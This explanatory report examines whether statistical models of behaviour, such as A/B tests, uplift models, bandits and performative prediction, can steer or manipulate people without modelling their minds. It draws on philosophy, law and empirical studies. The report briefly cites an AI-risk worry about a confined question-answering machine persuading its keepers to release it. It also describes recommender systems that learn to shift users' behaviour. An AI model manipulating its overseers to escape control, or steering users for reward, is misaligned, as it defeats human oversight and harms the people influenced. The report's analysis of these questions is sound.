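# Can purely statistical models of population behaviour enable manipulation without modelling minds?

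## What counts as a purely statistical model, and what counts as manipulation

A purely statistical model of behaviour is fitted to records of what people did in which circumstances, and has no variable defined as a belief, desire or intention. Such a model is population-level when its users both fit and apply it to a group, knowing nothing about the particular person they want to influence. Advertisers and online platforms routinely use models like this. It is less clear whether such a model is enough to manipulate anyone, because manipulation in its familiar form looks like a skill in reading minds.

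A telephone con artist and a news site's algorithm can both change what people do, but only the con artist uses theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do. He works out that the woman he has called lives alone, trusts her bank and fears for her savings, so he tells her that the bank has found a thief in her account. The algorithm shows one headline to 1,000 readers and a different headline to 1,000 others, counts 30 clicks on the first and 50 on the second, and then shows everybody the second. It uses only those two counts, so the same method would work just as well on pigeons pecking at a screen.

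### Five kinds of model

Models of behaviour differ in how much psychology they contain. A charity that sends fundraising appeals could use any of the following models, listed from least psychology to most. The figures are invented.

- A population average is a single rate for a group. Four per cent of the people who receive the charity's letter send money.
- A response model relates the chance of an action to the message, offer or reward that a person gets. Among people over sixty, a letter with a photograph of one child brings gifts from 5 per cent, and a letter full of statistics from 3 per cent.
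- A sequence model predicts a person's next action from past actions and outcomes, using an internal state that nobody has labelled. A neural network takes in the dates of a donor's past letters and gifts and puts the chance of a gift this month at 12 per cent.
- A cognitive model has parts that its makers intend to match psychological processes. Each donor carries a running estimate of how rewarding it is to give, and a learning rate sets how far each thank-you letter moves that estimate.
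- An explicit model of beliefs and desires has mental states as named variables. The donor believes that the charity wastes little and wants to help children, and the model works out from this what she would do if she read a report of fraud.

The clear cases are a donation rate, which contains no theory of the donor's mind, and a model with a variable called "belief", which plainly does. The disputed cases lie between them. A response model contains no psychology, but the person who wrote the two letters it compares may well have understood donors, so some theory of mind can enter through the choice of messages. Nobody has defined a belief in a sequence model, but training may have produced internal states that function as beliefs. These would amount to an implicit model of minds, and whether sequence models contain one has to be tested on the models themselves. Cognitive models are borderline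 because a learning rate is neither a belief nor a desire, but the estimate it updates is close to an expectation.

Much commercial practice needs only the simpler models. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, define "Automated Influence" as the use of AI to collect and analyse people's data and to deliver targeted interventions meant to shape their behaviour. They distinguish targeting that matches people with products or content they may like from targeting that tailors the message to the person, sometimes with a "persuasion profile", an inference about which tactics work on that individual. They found little public information on how widely companies use such profiles, but point out that A/B testing, a common and less invasive practice, does a similar job. A company tries several messages on each target group and keeps whichever persuades that group best, without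 assigning anyone a profile.

The same paper describes behaviour as, at a minimum, a function of a person's beliefs and desires given the options open to her. Search results can change her beliefs, advertisements can change her desires, and a platform's layout can change her options. A system can make any of these changes without representing what it changes. For example, software that stores only clicks can choose a headline that leaves a thousand readers with a false belief.

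### Forecasting a group, forecasting a person, changing what people do

The question of whether statistics can replace mind-reading treats three abilities as one. If the charity sends 100,000 letters and past experience puts the rate of giving at 4 per cent, it can expect about 4,000 gifts. If the rate holds and the recipients decide independently, the standard deviation of that total is √(100,000 × 0.04 × 0.96), or about 62, so the forecast will miss by more than about 120 gifts only one time in twenty. This is a very good forecast for the group, but for any one recipient the same rate supports only the guess that she will not give. That guess is right 96 times in 100 but identifies none of the 4,000 donors.

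Changing behaviour is different from predicting it. Suppose 3.5 per cent of these people would have given without a letter. The letter's treatment effect, the difference between what people did and what the same people would have done without it, is then half a percentage point, or 500 of the 4,000 gifts. A doner who gives every month is the easiest person on the list to predict and among the least worth writing to. In marketers' terms, which Benn and Lazar repeat, targeting tries to separate the "persuadables" from the "sure things", the "lost causes" and the "do not disturbs", whom an appeal would make less likely to give.

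So one ability can exist without the others. An insurer can forecast next year's burglary claims without being able to prevent any burglaries. The headline algorithm changes what readers do but cannot forecast what any particular reader will do.

Benn and Lazar use the term "stochastic manipulation" for interventions with small effects of this kind, which have a low chance of changing any given person's behaviour but still move a group. They think online behavioural advertising is not much more effective than other advertising, and they do not think that a small chance of being swayed gravely wrongs the person swayed. They are concerned about power, because a shift of a fraction of a percentage point can decide an election and few people have the means to produce one. Their argument is philosophical and depends on the small average effects being real, which only field experiments can establish.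 If the effects are real, forecasting individuals matters much less than one might suppose.

### Does a manipulator have to mean it?

Even if the headline algorithm does shift behaviour, one objection is that it cannot manipulate anybody because it does not intend anything. Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, report an example from the philosopher Marcia Baron, in which somebody apologises for having manipulated a friend and adds that she never meant to and had no idea she was doing it. The apology sounds odd, Baron argues, because it treats manipulation as something a person can do unintentionally. Many philosophers accept a general requirement that only a being that can form intentions can manipulate. This requirement fits ordinary cases, where the manipulators are people, and it fits the practice of blaming manipulators, which seems to make sense only for things that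 can intend. If the requirement holds and software cannot intend, then software is at most an instrument used by a human manipulator.

Philosophers who accept some requirement of this sort disagree about its content. Baron requires that the manipulator intend to get the other person to do something and have too little concern for that person as an agent, but she need not think of what she is doing as manipulation. Kate Manne is more lenient. In her example, Joan gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her, and Manne counts this as manipulation even though Joan has no conscious wish to make them feel guilty. Robert Noggle is stricter and holds that manipulators intend their victims to violate some norm that governs belief, desire or emotion.

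These requirements concern the manipulator's own mind, and only Noggle's also demands some understanding of the victim's. A door-to-door salesman might notice that people buy more when he mentions their neighbours, without knowing why. He intends to make a sale and cares little how he does it. On Baron's account he can manipulate his customers using only a model of how they respond, while on Noggle's he manipulates them only if he also intends their beliefs or feelings to go wrong. Most versions of the intention view therefore allow that a person can manipulate others using only statistics, but they exclude manipulation by the statistical system on its own.

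It is hard to say whether a system manipulates people when nobody intends the result. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) gives an invented example. An engineer at Instagram builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users, measuring interest by viewing time and clicks. After some training, it shows users of all political views extreme-right videos that urge insurrection, alongside advertisements for guns. Some viewers sympathise, while others are appalled but cannot look away. The engineer had expected the system to find things that people already liked. The appalled viewers may seem manipulated, although no human in the example set out to manipulate them.

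Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson try to account for such cases in "Manipulative machines", their chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They start from a worry in writing on AI risk that a machine confined to answering questions might persuade its keepers to release it. They build on definitions that describe the influence without referring to the influencer. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that she falls short of the ideals for them in ways that typically do not serve her interest. Allen Wood goes further and holds that institutions, such as advertising, can manipulate people when no individual does.

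Such definitions are too broad on their own, and Pepp and colleagues themselves give two counterexamples. Jane is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. A thin, straight streak of mud looks like a crack to her, and it gives her a false belief, a pointless desire to step around it and a moment of fear. Daniel has recently left a destructive relationship built on drinking. In a shop, he sees a stranger who resembles his former partner and feels an overwhelming urge to buy alcohol. The mud and the stranger influence Jane and Daniel in the way the definitions describe, but neither manipulates them.

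They fix this by adding a condition. A feature or behaviour counts as manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence, either on the person concerned or on others like her. The mud fails this condition because its resemblance to a crack is not caused by the effect cracks have on Jane. Joan's presents meet it, since she gives them partly because such presents make neglectful relatives feel guilty, whatever she tells herself. An advertising algorithm also meets it, since it displays an advertisement because of the estimated chance that the user will respond.

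During the trial, the headline algorithm shows readers the second headline at random, so the headline's effect does not explain why a reader sees it. After the trial, she sees it because it drew 50 clicks and the first drew 30, so it satisfies the condition. Whether readers also fell short of some ideal depends on why they clicked. They did if the second headline promised something that the article did not contain, but not if it was simply clearer. The click count is the same in both cases, so a system that has only that count cannot distinguish persuasion from manipulation, and neither can an observer who sees only the system's data.

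Pepp and colleagues offer the condition as necessary, without claiming a complete definition. They also consider treating talk of manipulative machines as a useful figure of speech, but think it more promising to ask which concept of manipulation would serve people best. They argue that a concept that doesn't require intention directs regulators to repeated, systematic sources of influence and spares them from judging what somebody was thinking. That is a good reason to adopt the concept, but it doesn't prove that machines manipulate in the ordinary sense of the word. Pepp and colleagues doubt that the word has a single ordinary sense.

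### Being manipulated

Klenk (2022), in *Manipulation, injustice, and technology*, approaches manipulation from the victim's side, arguing that a person's behaviour is manipulated if and only if an injustice explains it in the right way. His main example is Shakespeare's Othello, whom Iago tricks into believing that Desdemona has been unfaithful. Klenk argues that if Iago were a cyborg, whatever is wrong with Othello's belief would still be wrong with it. If Othello had got the same belief from a bad dream, the story would be tragic but would involve no manipulation. The belief need not be false, because Othello could still complain about how he came to know of Desdemona's infidelity if it were real.

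Not every injustice in a person's past counts. Klenk borrows David Enoch's case of a hostage who finds a piano in the cellar where she is held and comes to love playing it. Her passion for the piano results from an injustice, but she could have acquired it in similar circumstances without the injustice, so Klenk does not call it manipulated. He admits that he has no full account of which explanations are relevant. Applying the view also requires a theory of justice. Two people might agree on every fact about the misleading headline but disagree about whether it wrongs its readers, and therefore about whether anyone had been manipulated.

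Klenk's companion account of the manipulator applies more directly to statistical systems. On this account, manipulators are negligent because they choose a means of influence that works, without choosing it to show the other person any reasons. An algorithm that ranks headlines by clicks comes close to fitting this description. Applied strictly, however, the account would also make a clear and honest headline manipulative if the algorithm had picked it for clicks alone. Negligence of this kind seems more like a warning sign of manipulation than a full definition of it.

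Laypeople, like philosophers, disagree about what makes something manipulation. Klenk mentions an unpublished experiment in which he and two colleagues gave laypeople short descriptions of standard cases, including Othello's. The participants agreed that the cases were manipulation but differed significantly over what made them so: deception, harm, being "played", or unconscious influence.

### Incentive, intent, covertness, harm

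Computer scientists need a definition of manipulation that lets them measure it. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) review definitions of manipulation and find that they vary along four dimensions.

A system has an incentive to influence people when doing so would raise the reward it receives in training. Researchers can look for this incentive by drawing a diagram of the system's decisions, the person's state and the reward. If a path runs from a decision to the reward through the person's state, the system can gain by changing the person. A recommender trained to maximise its total reward over many steps has such a path, because what it shows users today changes how they respond tomorrow. An algorithm that scores single clicks has an incentive to get each click but far less opportunity to change the user. An incentive is neither sufficient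 nor necessary for manipulation, because a system may never learn to act on it, and a system with random settings could, very improbably, behave manipulatively without one.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a thin sense that makes no claim about an inner life. A system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. This definition separates systematic patterns from accidents, such as a harmful message that a system happens to try once while exploring its options. They discuss a test from Kenton and colleagues, which is whether the system would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Many simple systems might pass. For example, a headline algorithm that keeps testing will switch headlines when readers' habits change, even though it has no model of any reader. Requiring intent in this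 thin sense therefore need not mean requiring theory of mind. There is no agreement on whether the requirement should be this thin.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think it is probably necessary for manipulation. They argue that someone who knows about the influence is being persuaded if they assent to it and coerced if they don't. Benn and Lazar reject this, saying that many weaknesses of judgement operate just as strongly in people who know about them. Their argument seems stronger. A person can know exactly why an app sends a notification at bedtime, resent it, and still pick up the phone, and it would be odd to call that coercion. Covertness is also hard to measure, because asking people whether a system influenced them may prompt them to say yes.

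Judging whether someone was harmed requires comparing how they fared with how they would have fared otherwise, and that baseline is hard to choose. For a social media feed, it might be a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's, or no platform at all. People's opinions also change without any recommender, so a change is not in itself a harm. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues give the counterexample of a program that orders mathematics exercises so that pupils learn more. Such a program is meant to influence pupils and would be useless if it didn't.

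### The law, and a working definition

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person", as quoted in Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The text also mentions groups of persons, so it covers influence on a population. The word "purposefully" suggests that intent is required, but "effect" suggests that it isn't. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* interprets the ban as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate.

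The ban on manipulation took effect on 2 February 2025 (Evans and Nance, 2025, *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act*). An amending regulation of July 2026 postponed other parts of the Act and added two new prohibitions to Article 5, which apply from December 2026. According to *Did the Digital Omnibus delay the EU AI Act?*, the regulation rolled back nothing already in force, so the ban still applies.

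In this report, a system manipulates people when it changes what they do in a way that bypasses or weakens their own judgement, and when it behaves that way partly because doing so has that effect. The first half of this definition comes from Barnhill and Wood, the second from Pepp and colleagues. The definition does not require intention, covertness or harm, though each may make a case worse. The first half is much harder to test. Many experiments show only steering, meaning that a system moved people towards a chosen action. To tell whether the system bypassed those people's judgement or simply taught them something useful, we need further evidence about the message and how they interpreted it.

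If manipulation requires intention, a purely statistical system never manipulates by itself. The manipulator is whoever deploys the system to get a result without caring how it comes about. If there is no such person, the system steers people, possibly harmfully, without manipulation. Requiring intention changes who is to blame, but not how far the system can influence people or how much information about their minds it would need to do so.

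## Theory: how response data alone can steer behaviour

To steer people, a system needs information about how they respond to its actions. Ordinary records of behaviour are less useful because they only show what people did in the circumstances they happened to be in.

### Predicting purchases and causing them

Suppose a shop can afford to advertise to only one of two groups, each of 10,000 people. In group X, 20 per cent buy whether or not they see the advert. In group Y, 2 per cent buy without the advert and 4 per cent buy with it. A model trained to predict purchases ranks group X higher. Its forecast is correct, as 2,000 people see the advert and buy, but all of them would have bought anyway. In group Y only 400 people would buy, but the advert would cause 200 of those purchases. An uplift model ranks group Y higher because it estimates how much the advert changes each kind of person's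 chance of buying.

Statisticians mark the difference in their notation. P(purchase | advert) is the share of buyers among people who saw the advert. P(purchase | do(advert)) is the share who would buy if the shop showed it to everyone in the group. The two differ when whatever leads people to see the advert also affects whether they buy. If a shop advertises shoes only to people who have just searched for them, and 8 per cent of those people buy shoes compared with 1 per cent of everyone else, the advert will seem to increase sales even if it has no effect.

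For people with features x, the treatment effect is

τ(x) = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | X = x]

where Y(1) is what a person does if she gets the advert, Y(0) is what she does if she doesn't, and E is the average over everyone with those features. Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021), in *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, give this formula and point out the difficulty with it, which is that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person. Random assignment gets round this. If the shop tosses a coin for each person, the people who get the advert and the people who don't will be alike on average in every respect, including their beliefs, desires and moods. The difference between the two purchase rates then estimates τ(x). The shop does not need to know what moves its customers, because the coin has spread it evenly over both groups.

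The simplest way to build an uplift model is to fit one model to the people who got the advert and another to those who did not, then subtract the second model's predictions from the first's. *Uplift Regression* (2019) traces this method to work from 2001. Each model is fitted to predict purchases accurately, rather than the difference the advert makes. When purchase rates are around 20 per cent and the effect is half a percentage point, small errors in the two models can easily be larger than the effect.

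Targeting can still work when estimates of an offer's effect are quite wrong. In an example from Fernández-Loría and Provost, a firm wants to send an offer to anyone whose chance of buying would rise by at least one percentage point as a result. Suppose the true effect on some customer is two points. If a model estimates nine points, the firm correctly sends the offer despite the large error. If the model estimates 0.9 points, the error is much smaller, but the firm wrongly withholds the offer. Fernández-Loría and Provost also argue that targeting based on non-experimental data, or on a plain prediction of who will buy, can sometimes work as well as targeting based on a causal model, which would explain why so many firms rely on such predictions. Targeting the likeliest buyers works when they are also the people the advert influences most. It fails for groups X and Y, and without an experiment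 the shop cannot know which situation it is in.

### Trial and error with a contextual bandit

A contextual bandit is an algorithm that tries different options on different kinds of people and shifts towards whatever gets the wanted response. The name comes from the "one-armed bandit", a slot machine, because the algorithm resembles a gambler who tries several machines to find out which pays best. An app that uses one to choose messages would repeat these steps for every visit:

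1. The algorithm observes some features of the user, such as the time of day and the kind of phone.
2. It chooses a message. Nine times in ten it picks the one with the highest estimated response rate for users with those features, and one time in ten it picks at random.
3. It records the features, the message, the probability with which it chose that message, and whether the user responded.
4. It updates its estimate of the response rate for that message among such users, and waits for the next visit.

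The method depends on the random choices in step 2. A message with a true response rate of 5 per cent has a 36 per cent chance of getting no response from the first 20 people who see it. An algorithm that always picked the message with the best results so far might then never show it again. Analysts can use the probabilities recorded in step 3 to correct for the algorithm showing some messages far more often than others.

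*Contextual Multi-Armed Bandits for Causal Marketing* (2018) defines uplift as the response to a message minus the response to no message. The algorithm can estimate both if sending nothing is one of its options. Otherwise, it may find the better of two messages without discovering that both put people off. Fernández-Loría and Provost wrote in 2021 that few firms could run a system that explores and learns as it goes, and that firms much more often trained a model once and then deployed it. A firm can also estimate the same effects with a randomised trial, though more slowly.

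### A worked example

Suppose the app wants its users to sign up for something, and half of them usually open it in the morning and half in the evening. It has two messages, and the true sign-up rates (invented, like those for the shop) are these:

| | Message A | Message B |
|---|---|---|
| Morning users | 3% | 5% |
| Evening users | 6% | 4% |
| All users | 4.5% | 4.5% |

A test on all users together would find no difference between the messages. Sending B to morning users and A to evening users raises the average sign-up rate to 5.5 per cent. Out of a million people, 55,000 would sign up, compared with 45,000 if everyone received the same message.

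The app doesn't know these rates at the start, so it has to find them by experiment. If n morning users see each message, the difference between the two observed rates has a standard error of √([0.03 × 0.97 + 0.05 × 0.95] / n). By the usual convention, an experimenter accepts a difference as real if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. For a trial to have an 80 per cent chance of passing that test, the true difference has to lie a further 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, so 0.02 must equal 2.8 standard errors. Solving for n gives

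n = 2.8² × (0.0291 + 0.0475) / 0.02² ≈ 1,500

people per message. Telling 4 per cent from 6 per cent among evening users takes about 1,860 per message, because higher rates are noisier. The whole experiment therefore uses about 6,700 people. Half of them get the worse message for their cluster, which costs the app about 67 sign-ups. It recovers these from the first 6,700 people or so who get the right message afterwards.

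This arithmetic assumes someone has already thought to divide users by time of day. An analyst who tried twenty meaningless ways of dividing them would expect about one to pass the test by luck, so searching for clusters requires either a larger sample or a second trial to confirm the results.

The app ends up with four rates and, like the headline algorithm with its clicks, contains no explanation of them. Some theorems show that sufficiently capable agents must contain a model of their world, but these theorems apply to systems that can pursue many different goals. The app, which uses four numbers to serve one goal, is far from such a system. It does use one fact about each person, though. A strictly population-level system would gain nothing here, because A and B do equally well on average. It would gain only if one message did better overall.

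### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In the examples so far, the model chose a message and the message changed behaviour. A forecast can also change behaviour directly. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces this idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that any economic forecast published with enough authority would alter the economy and so falsify itself. In one of the survey's modern examples, a video site that predicts a visitor will like a video displays it prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. In another, a traffic service that predicts an empty road sends drivers onto it, and the road fills up.

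In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a published forecast can be correct even when people react to it, so Morgenstern had been too pessimistic. If voters like to back a winner, a candidate whom the polls put at share ŷ might actually get 0.3 + 0.4ŷ. A published forecast of 30 per cent would then produce a result of 42 per cent, but a forecast of 50 per cent would produce 50 per cent. Such a self-consistent forecast exists whenever the outcome varies continuously with the forecast. If the outcome is plotted against the forecast, with both running from 0 to 100 per cent, a continuous curve from the left side of the square to the right must meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

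Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, brought this feedback into the theory of machine learning, which had assumed that a model's predictions leave the data alone. They write D(θ) for the data that people generate once a model with settings θ is in use. The performative risk of the model is its average error on those data: PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)). If D(φ) stands for the data collected under an earlier model, the same quantity splits into two parts:

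PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

A firm can reduce the first part by describing people more accurately as they are now, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning. It can reduce the part in brackets by moving people towards more predictable behaviour, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call steering. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) gives the example of a video platform that rewards creators for consistency, so that the popularity of their videos becomes more predictable. A firm that wants only accurate forecasts can therefore profit from changing how people behave.

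Most firms deal with the feedback by retraining. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes this as a repeated cycle in which the firm optimises its model and then shifts the data by deploying it. In the election example, a pollster who begins with 30 per cent and always publishes the last result as the next forecast gets 42 per cent, then 46.8, then 48.7, closing 60 per cent of the remaining gap to 50 each time. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general convergence result. Let ε measure how strongly the data shift when the model changes, β how sharply the slope of the loss (the penalty for errors) changes with the data, and γ how steeply the loss curves around its minimum. If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges on a single stable model, and each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ/γ. If people react too strongly, convergence is not guaranteed. For example,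 a traffic service whose users all obey it could keep switching everyone between two roads from one day to the next.

A stable model need not be a good one. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data that the firm collects there never contradict the model, although a different model might produce different data and fit them better. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that social events can always be predicted accurately and efficiently, however the predictions affect people, but that the resulting predictions are often undesirable. The accuracy of a forecast therefore doesn't show whether it influenced people. For example, *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) mentions predictions of illness that are meant to help prevent the illness, and these turn out to be false when they succeed.

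### Performative power

How much a platform gains from steering depends on how far it can move people. Hardt and colleagues define performative power as

P = sup over f of (1/|U|) Σ E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here U is the set of users, z(u) is what user u does now, and z_f(u) is what she would do if the platform made the change f. The formula averages the distance between z(u) and z_f(u) over all users, then takes the largest average that any available change could produce. The result resembles a treatment effect, and an investigator can also estimate it by experiment, without knowing why users respond, what the platform is trying to achieve or whether it succeeds.

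The same paper proves that the loss of a firm that trains only on past data is at most 4LP higher than that of a firm that steers perfectly, where P is the firm's performative power and L measures how fast its loss changes with the data. A firm with no performative power therefore gains nothing by trying to steer. In the paper's model market, power is greatest when a monopoly can tailor its decisions to every individual, and it falls to zero when two firms offer perfect substitutes. Platforms are rarely perfect substitutes, however, and the model assumes that users know the ranking rule and respond to it with perfect rationality, which real users do not. The results are therefore better evidence of whether competition and personalisation raise or lower power than of by how much.

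To gauge the size of such effects, Hardt and colleagues used an earlier study of search advertising. Moving an advert from the second slot to the first added 0.0048 clicks per showing to a base rate of about 0.023, an increase of 21 per cent. In *An engine not a camera*, Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) gave more than 80 people a browser extension that rearranged the results of each search at random, and collected about 57,000 searches over five months. Moving Google's top result down one place cut clicks on it by 42 per cent on average, and moving it down two places cut them by more than half. When they also added adverts or shopping boxes, on searches that normally have them, the top result lost 66 per cent of its clicks.

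If clicks depended only on stable preferences, the order of the results would make no difference. A search engine could exploit these effects knowing only the position of each link. This is steering in the opening section's sense, but it is not clear that it is manipulation. People who click the top result because it is usually the best are being sensible, and a platform misleads them only if it puts something worse there. There were also few volunteers, so the 42 per cent figure may not hold for everybody.

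Performative power measures the response to one change at one moment. Repeated exposure might do more, by changing what people like. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) analyses a model in which people's tastes move towards things they consume and enjoy, and away from things they consume and dislike. A person's tastes and each item are arrows in a space of attributes, and her liking for an item is the cosine of the angle between them, from −1 to 1. In the version of the model where people become less impressionable over time, if she starts almost indifferent to an item, at 0.1, and a site recommends it repeatedly, her liking rises to about 0.71 after nine exposures and 0.95 after thirty.

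To achieve this, the site needs only one bit of information, whether her first reaction was positive or negative. The arrows are a theory of her preferences that Dean and Morgenstern use in their analysis, but the site doesn't need them. Keeping her tastes roughly the same is harder. Dean and Morgenstern's method requires the site to know or estimate her initial preferences and to have items varied enough to balance its recommendations. In this model, a site needs to know more about a person to avoid changing her than to change her. This conclusion assumes that liking is self-reinforcing. Dean and Morgenstern acknowledge evidence that people also get bored with more of the same, which has the opposite effect.

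### Few repetitions and slow results

The worked example was easy because the two messages differed by two percentage points and sign-ups are quick to count. The sample needed grows with the inverse square of the difference. Telling 3 per cent from 3.2 per cent takes about 118,000 people per message. A large platform can find that many users in an afternoon, but a village council has too few residents. So for mass behaviour, the need for repetition mostly limits who can use the method.

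The restriction is much more serious for a single decision by a single person. Nobody can run a randomised trial on whether a particular minister will sign a particular treaty. A manipulator could experiment on similar people and apply the average result, but an average treatment effect of two percentage points is little help to someone who has one attempt.

Feedback can also be slow or missing. National votes, for example, happen only every few years, and the ballot is secret. Systems therefore usually optimise a stand-in that is quick to measure, such as clicks on a campaign's website. Fernández-Loría and Provost defend this by arguing that a stand-in need only rank the options or people correctly, even if its numbers are wrong. Their defence is fair when somebody has checked the ranking against the real outcome. Otherwise, a system can increase clicks without winning the candidate any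 more votes.

### Options nobody has tried

Response data cover only what somebody has already offered, so testing A against B can't find the best message if nobody has written it. One solution is to test parts of messages instead of whole ones. An email with five options each for the sender, opening, picture and ending has 625 possible versions, but a model that adds up the effects of the parts has only about twenty numbers to learn and can rank versions that nobody has received. The ranking fails if the parts interact, as when a joke weakens the effect of a sad picture. Another solution is to have a person or a language model write new messages and use response data to choose among them. This works, but the writer can then use theory of mind, as the writer of the charity's letters could.

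Sequences of actions are harder because there are so many possible sequences. *From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) describes a task in which a person chooses between two buttons 100 times. For each button, the experimenter must attach rewards to exactly 25 of the 100 turns, and tries to arrange the rewards so that the person presses button 1 as often as possible. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁶ possible arrangements, far too many to try them all.

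Dan and Loewenstein simulated a player who follows Q-learning, a simple cognitive model that keeps a running estimate of each button's value. Following a rule of thumb about first impressions, they put button 1's rewards at the start and button 2's at the end, and the simulated player chose button 1 on 55 per cent of turns. Optimising the arrangement with the correct model of the player raised this to 64 per cent, while optimising it with an incorrect model gave 53 per cent. When a neural network adjusted the rewards during play, the correct model gave 70 per cent and the incorrect one 52 per cent. The researchers knew exactly how the simulated player worked, and nobody knows that about a human being. Still, the results show that a model of the chooser can help a great deal when trial and error is not feasible, and that a wrong model can do worse than a rule of thumb.

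Hardt and Mendler-Dünner report a mathematical result by Lin and Zrnic (2024) on the same trade-off. A method that assumes a particular form for people's reactions keeps a permanent error if the assumption is wrong, but halving the rest of its error takes only four times the data. A bandit method that assumes almost nothing has no permanent error, but halving its guaranteed error takes about 2^(d+1) times the data, where d is the number of adjustable settings. For nine settings, that is 1,024 times the data. Assumptions about how people react therefore help most when data are scarce. They can take the form of a fitted curve and need not concern beliefs or desires.

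### People who change when the policy changes

People notice what others are doing to them and adapt. The economist Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976 against the statistical models that governments used to compare economic policies, which relied on regularities in past behaviour. He argued that people's decisions depend on the policies they expect, so a regularity found under one policy may disappear under the next. His remedy was to model what people want and expect, which makes his argument the most direct theoretical case for modelling minds.

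A bandit algorithm that never stops exploring will detect when an old message stops working, and if it retrains faster than people adapt, it can keep influencing them without modelling what they have learned. The convergence theorem of Perdomo and colleagues supports this when reactions are mild. Explicit models of strategic people also have problems. According to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, the standard assumption that people are perfectly rational predicts sudden jumps in behaviour that often do not occur in practice. Under the same assumption, the stable points that retraining would otherwise reach disappear as soon as some fraction of the population does not act strategically.

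However, continuous retraining can mislead when people learn to expect the intervention. Suppose an online shop sends a coupon to a random half of the customers who leave without paying. At first, 10 per cent of those without a coupon come back and buy, compared with 15 per cent of those with one. Customers gradually learn that coupons often follow, so they leave on purpose and wait for one. Now 4 per cent buy without a coupon and 15 per cent with one. The measured effect has risen from 5 points to 11, so a retrained model will recommend more coupons, although the effect grew only because the coupons reduced full-price sales. Each comparison correctly measures the effect of sending one more coupon at that time, but not the effect of having a coupon policy. To measure that, the shop would have to withhold coupons from whole towns, chosen at random, for long enough that customers there stopped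 expecting them. Each town would then count as roughly one observation, and a trial might take a year.

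## Forecasting studies: what behavioural data predict about groups and individuals

The charity in the opening section could forecast 4,000 gifts to within about 120 because its recipients decided independently. But in most real groups, people read the same news, copy their friends and respond to the same weather, and these shared influences make the group much harder to forecast.

### How far individual chance averages out

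If a million people decide independently whether to sign a petition, and each has a 5 per cent chance of signing, the formula used for the charity gives a standard deviation of about 218 for the number of signatures. A forecast of 50,000 will therefore usually be right to within 1 per cent.

Now suppose that the 5 per cent itself depends on the week's news and has a standard deviation, σ, of one percentage point. For n people with an average chance p of signing, the variance of the total is

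n p(1 − p) + n(n − 1)σ²

The first term is 47,500 and the second is about 100 million, so the standard deviation of the total rises to about 10,000. The typical error stays at a fifth of the total whether the group has a million members or a hundred million, because the second term grows with the square of n.

Even slight dependence between people's decisions can make a large group much harder to forecast. Here the correlation between any two people's decisions is σ²/p(1 − p), or about 0.002, which is too small to notice by watching individuals. Yet it makes the million people as hard to forecast, in percentage terms, as 475 people who decide independently. A forecaster can recover some of the lost accuracy by measuring the shared influence, for example by counting the first day's signatures.

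### Predicting traits and lives

Records of behaviour can reveal a good deal about individuals. In *Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior*, Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel (2013) collected the Facebook Likes of more than 58,000 American volunteers. They compressed each person's Likes into 100 numbers with no psychological labels, used regressions to predict the volunteers' characteristics from those numbers, and tested the predictions on people left out of the fitting. Given one gay man and one straight man, the model correctly distinguished them 88 per cent of the time. For a Democrat and a Republican, the figure was 85 per cent.

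Personality was harder to predict. The predictions correlated with questionnaire scores at 0.43 for openness and 0.29 for conscientiousness, so they accounted for about 18 and 8 per cent of the variation in those scores. These results later encouraged advertisers to try matching messages to personality, but the study did not predict people's behaviour or test any messages.

People's lives are much less predictable several years ahead. In *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration*, Salganik and colleagues (2020) gave 160 research teams data from the Fragile Families study, which had followed 4,242 American families since the birth of a child. The teams had 12,942 variables covering birth to age nine, from which to predict six outcomes at age fifteen, including the child's school grades, the household's material hardship and whether the family had been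 evicted. The organisers withheld some families' outcomes to score the entries.

The score was R², the share of squared error that a forecast removes compared with predicting the average for everyone. The best entries reached about 0.2 for hardship and grades, and about 0.05 for the other four outcomes. They were only slightly better than a regression on four variables picked by an expert. A few thousand families is a small sample for machine learning, so the result does not rule out better forecasts from more data. But it shows that thousands of extra facts about each person may add very little.

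In *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, Savcisens and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network called life2vec on Danish national registers, treating each person's diagnoses, jobs, income and moves like words in a text. The model used records up to the end of 2015 to predict which people aged 35 to 65 would die in the next four years. Its widely reported accuracy of 78 per cent was for a group in which half of the people had died.

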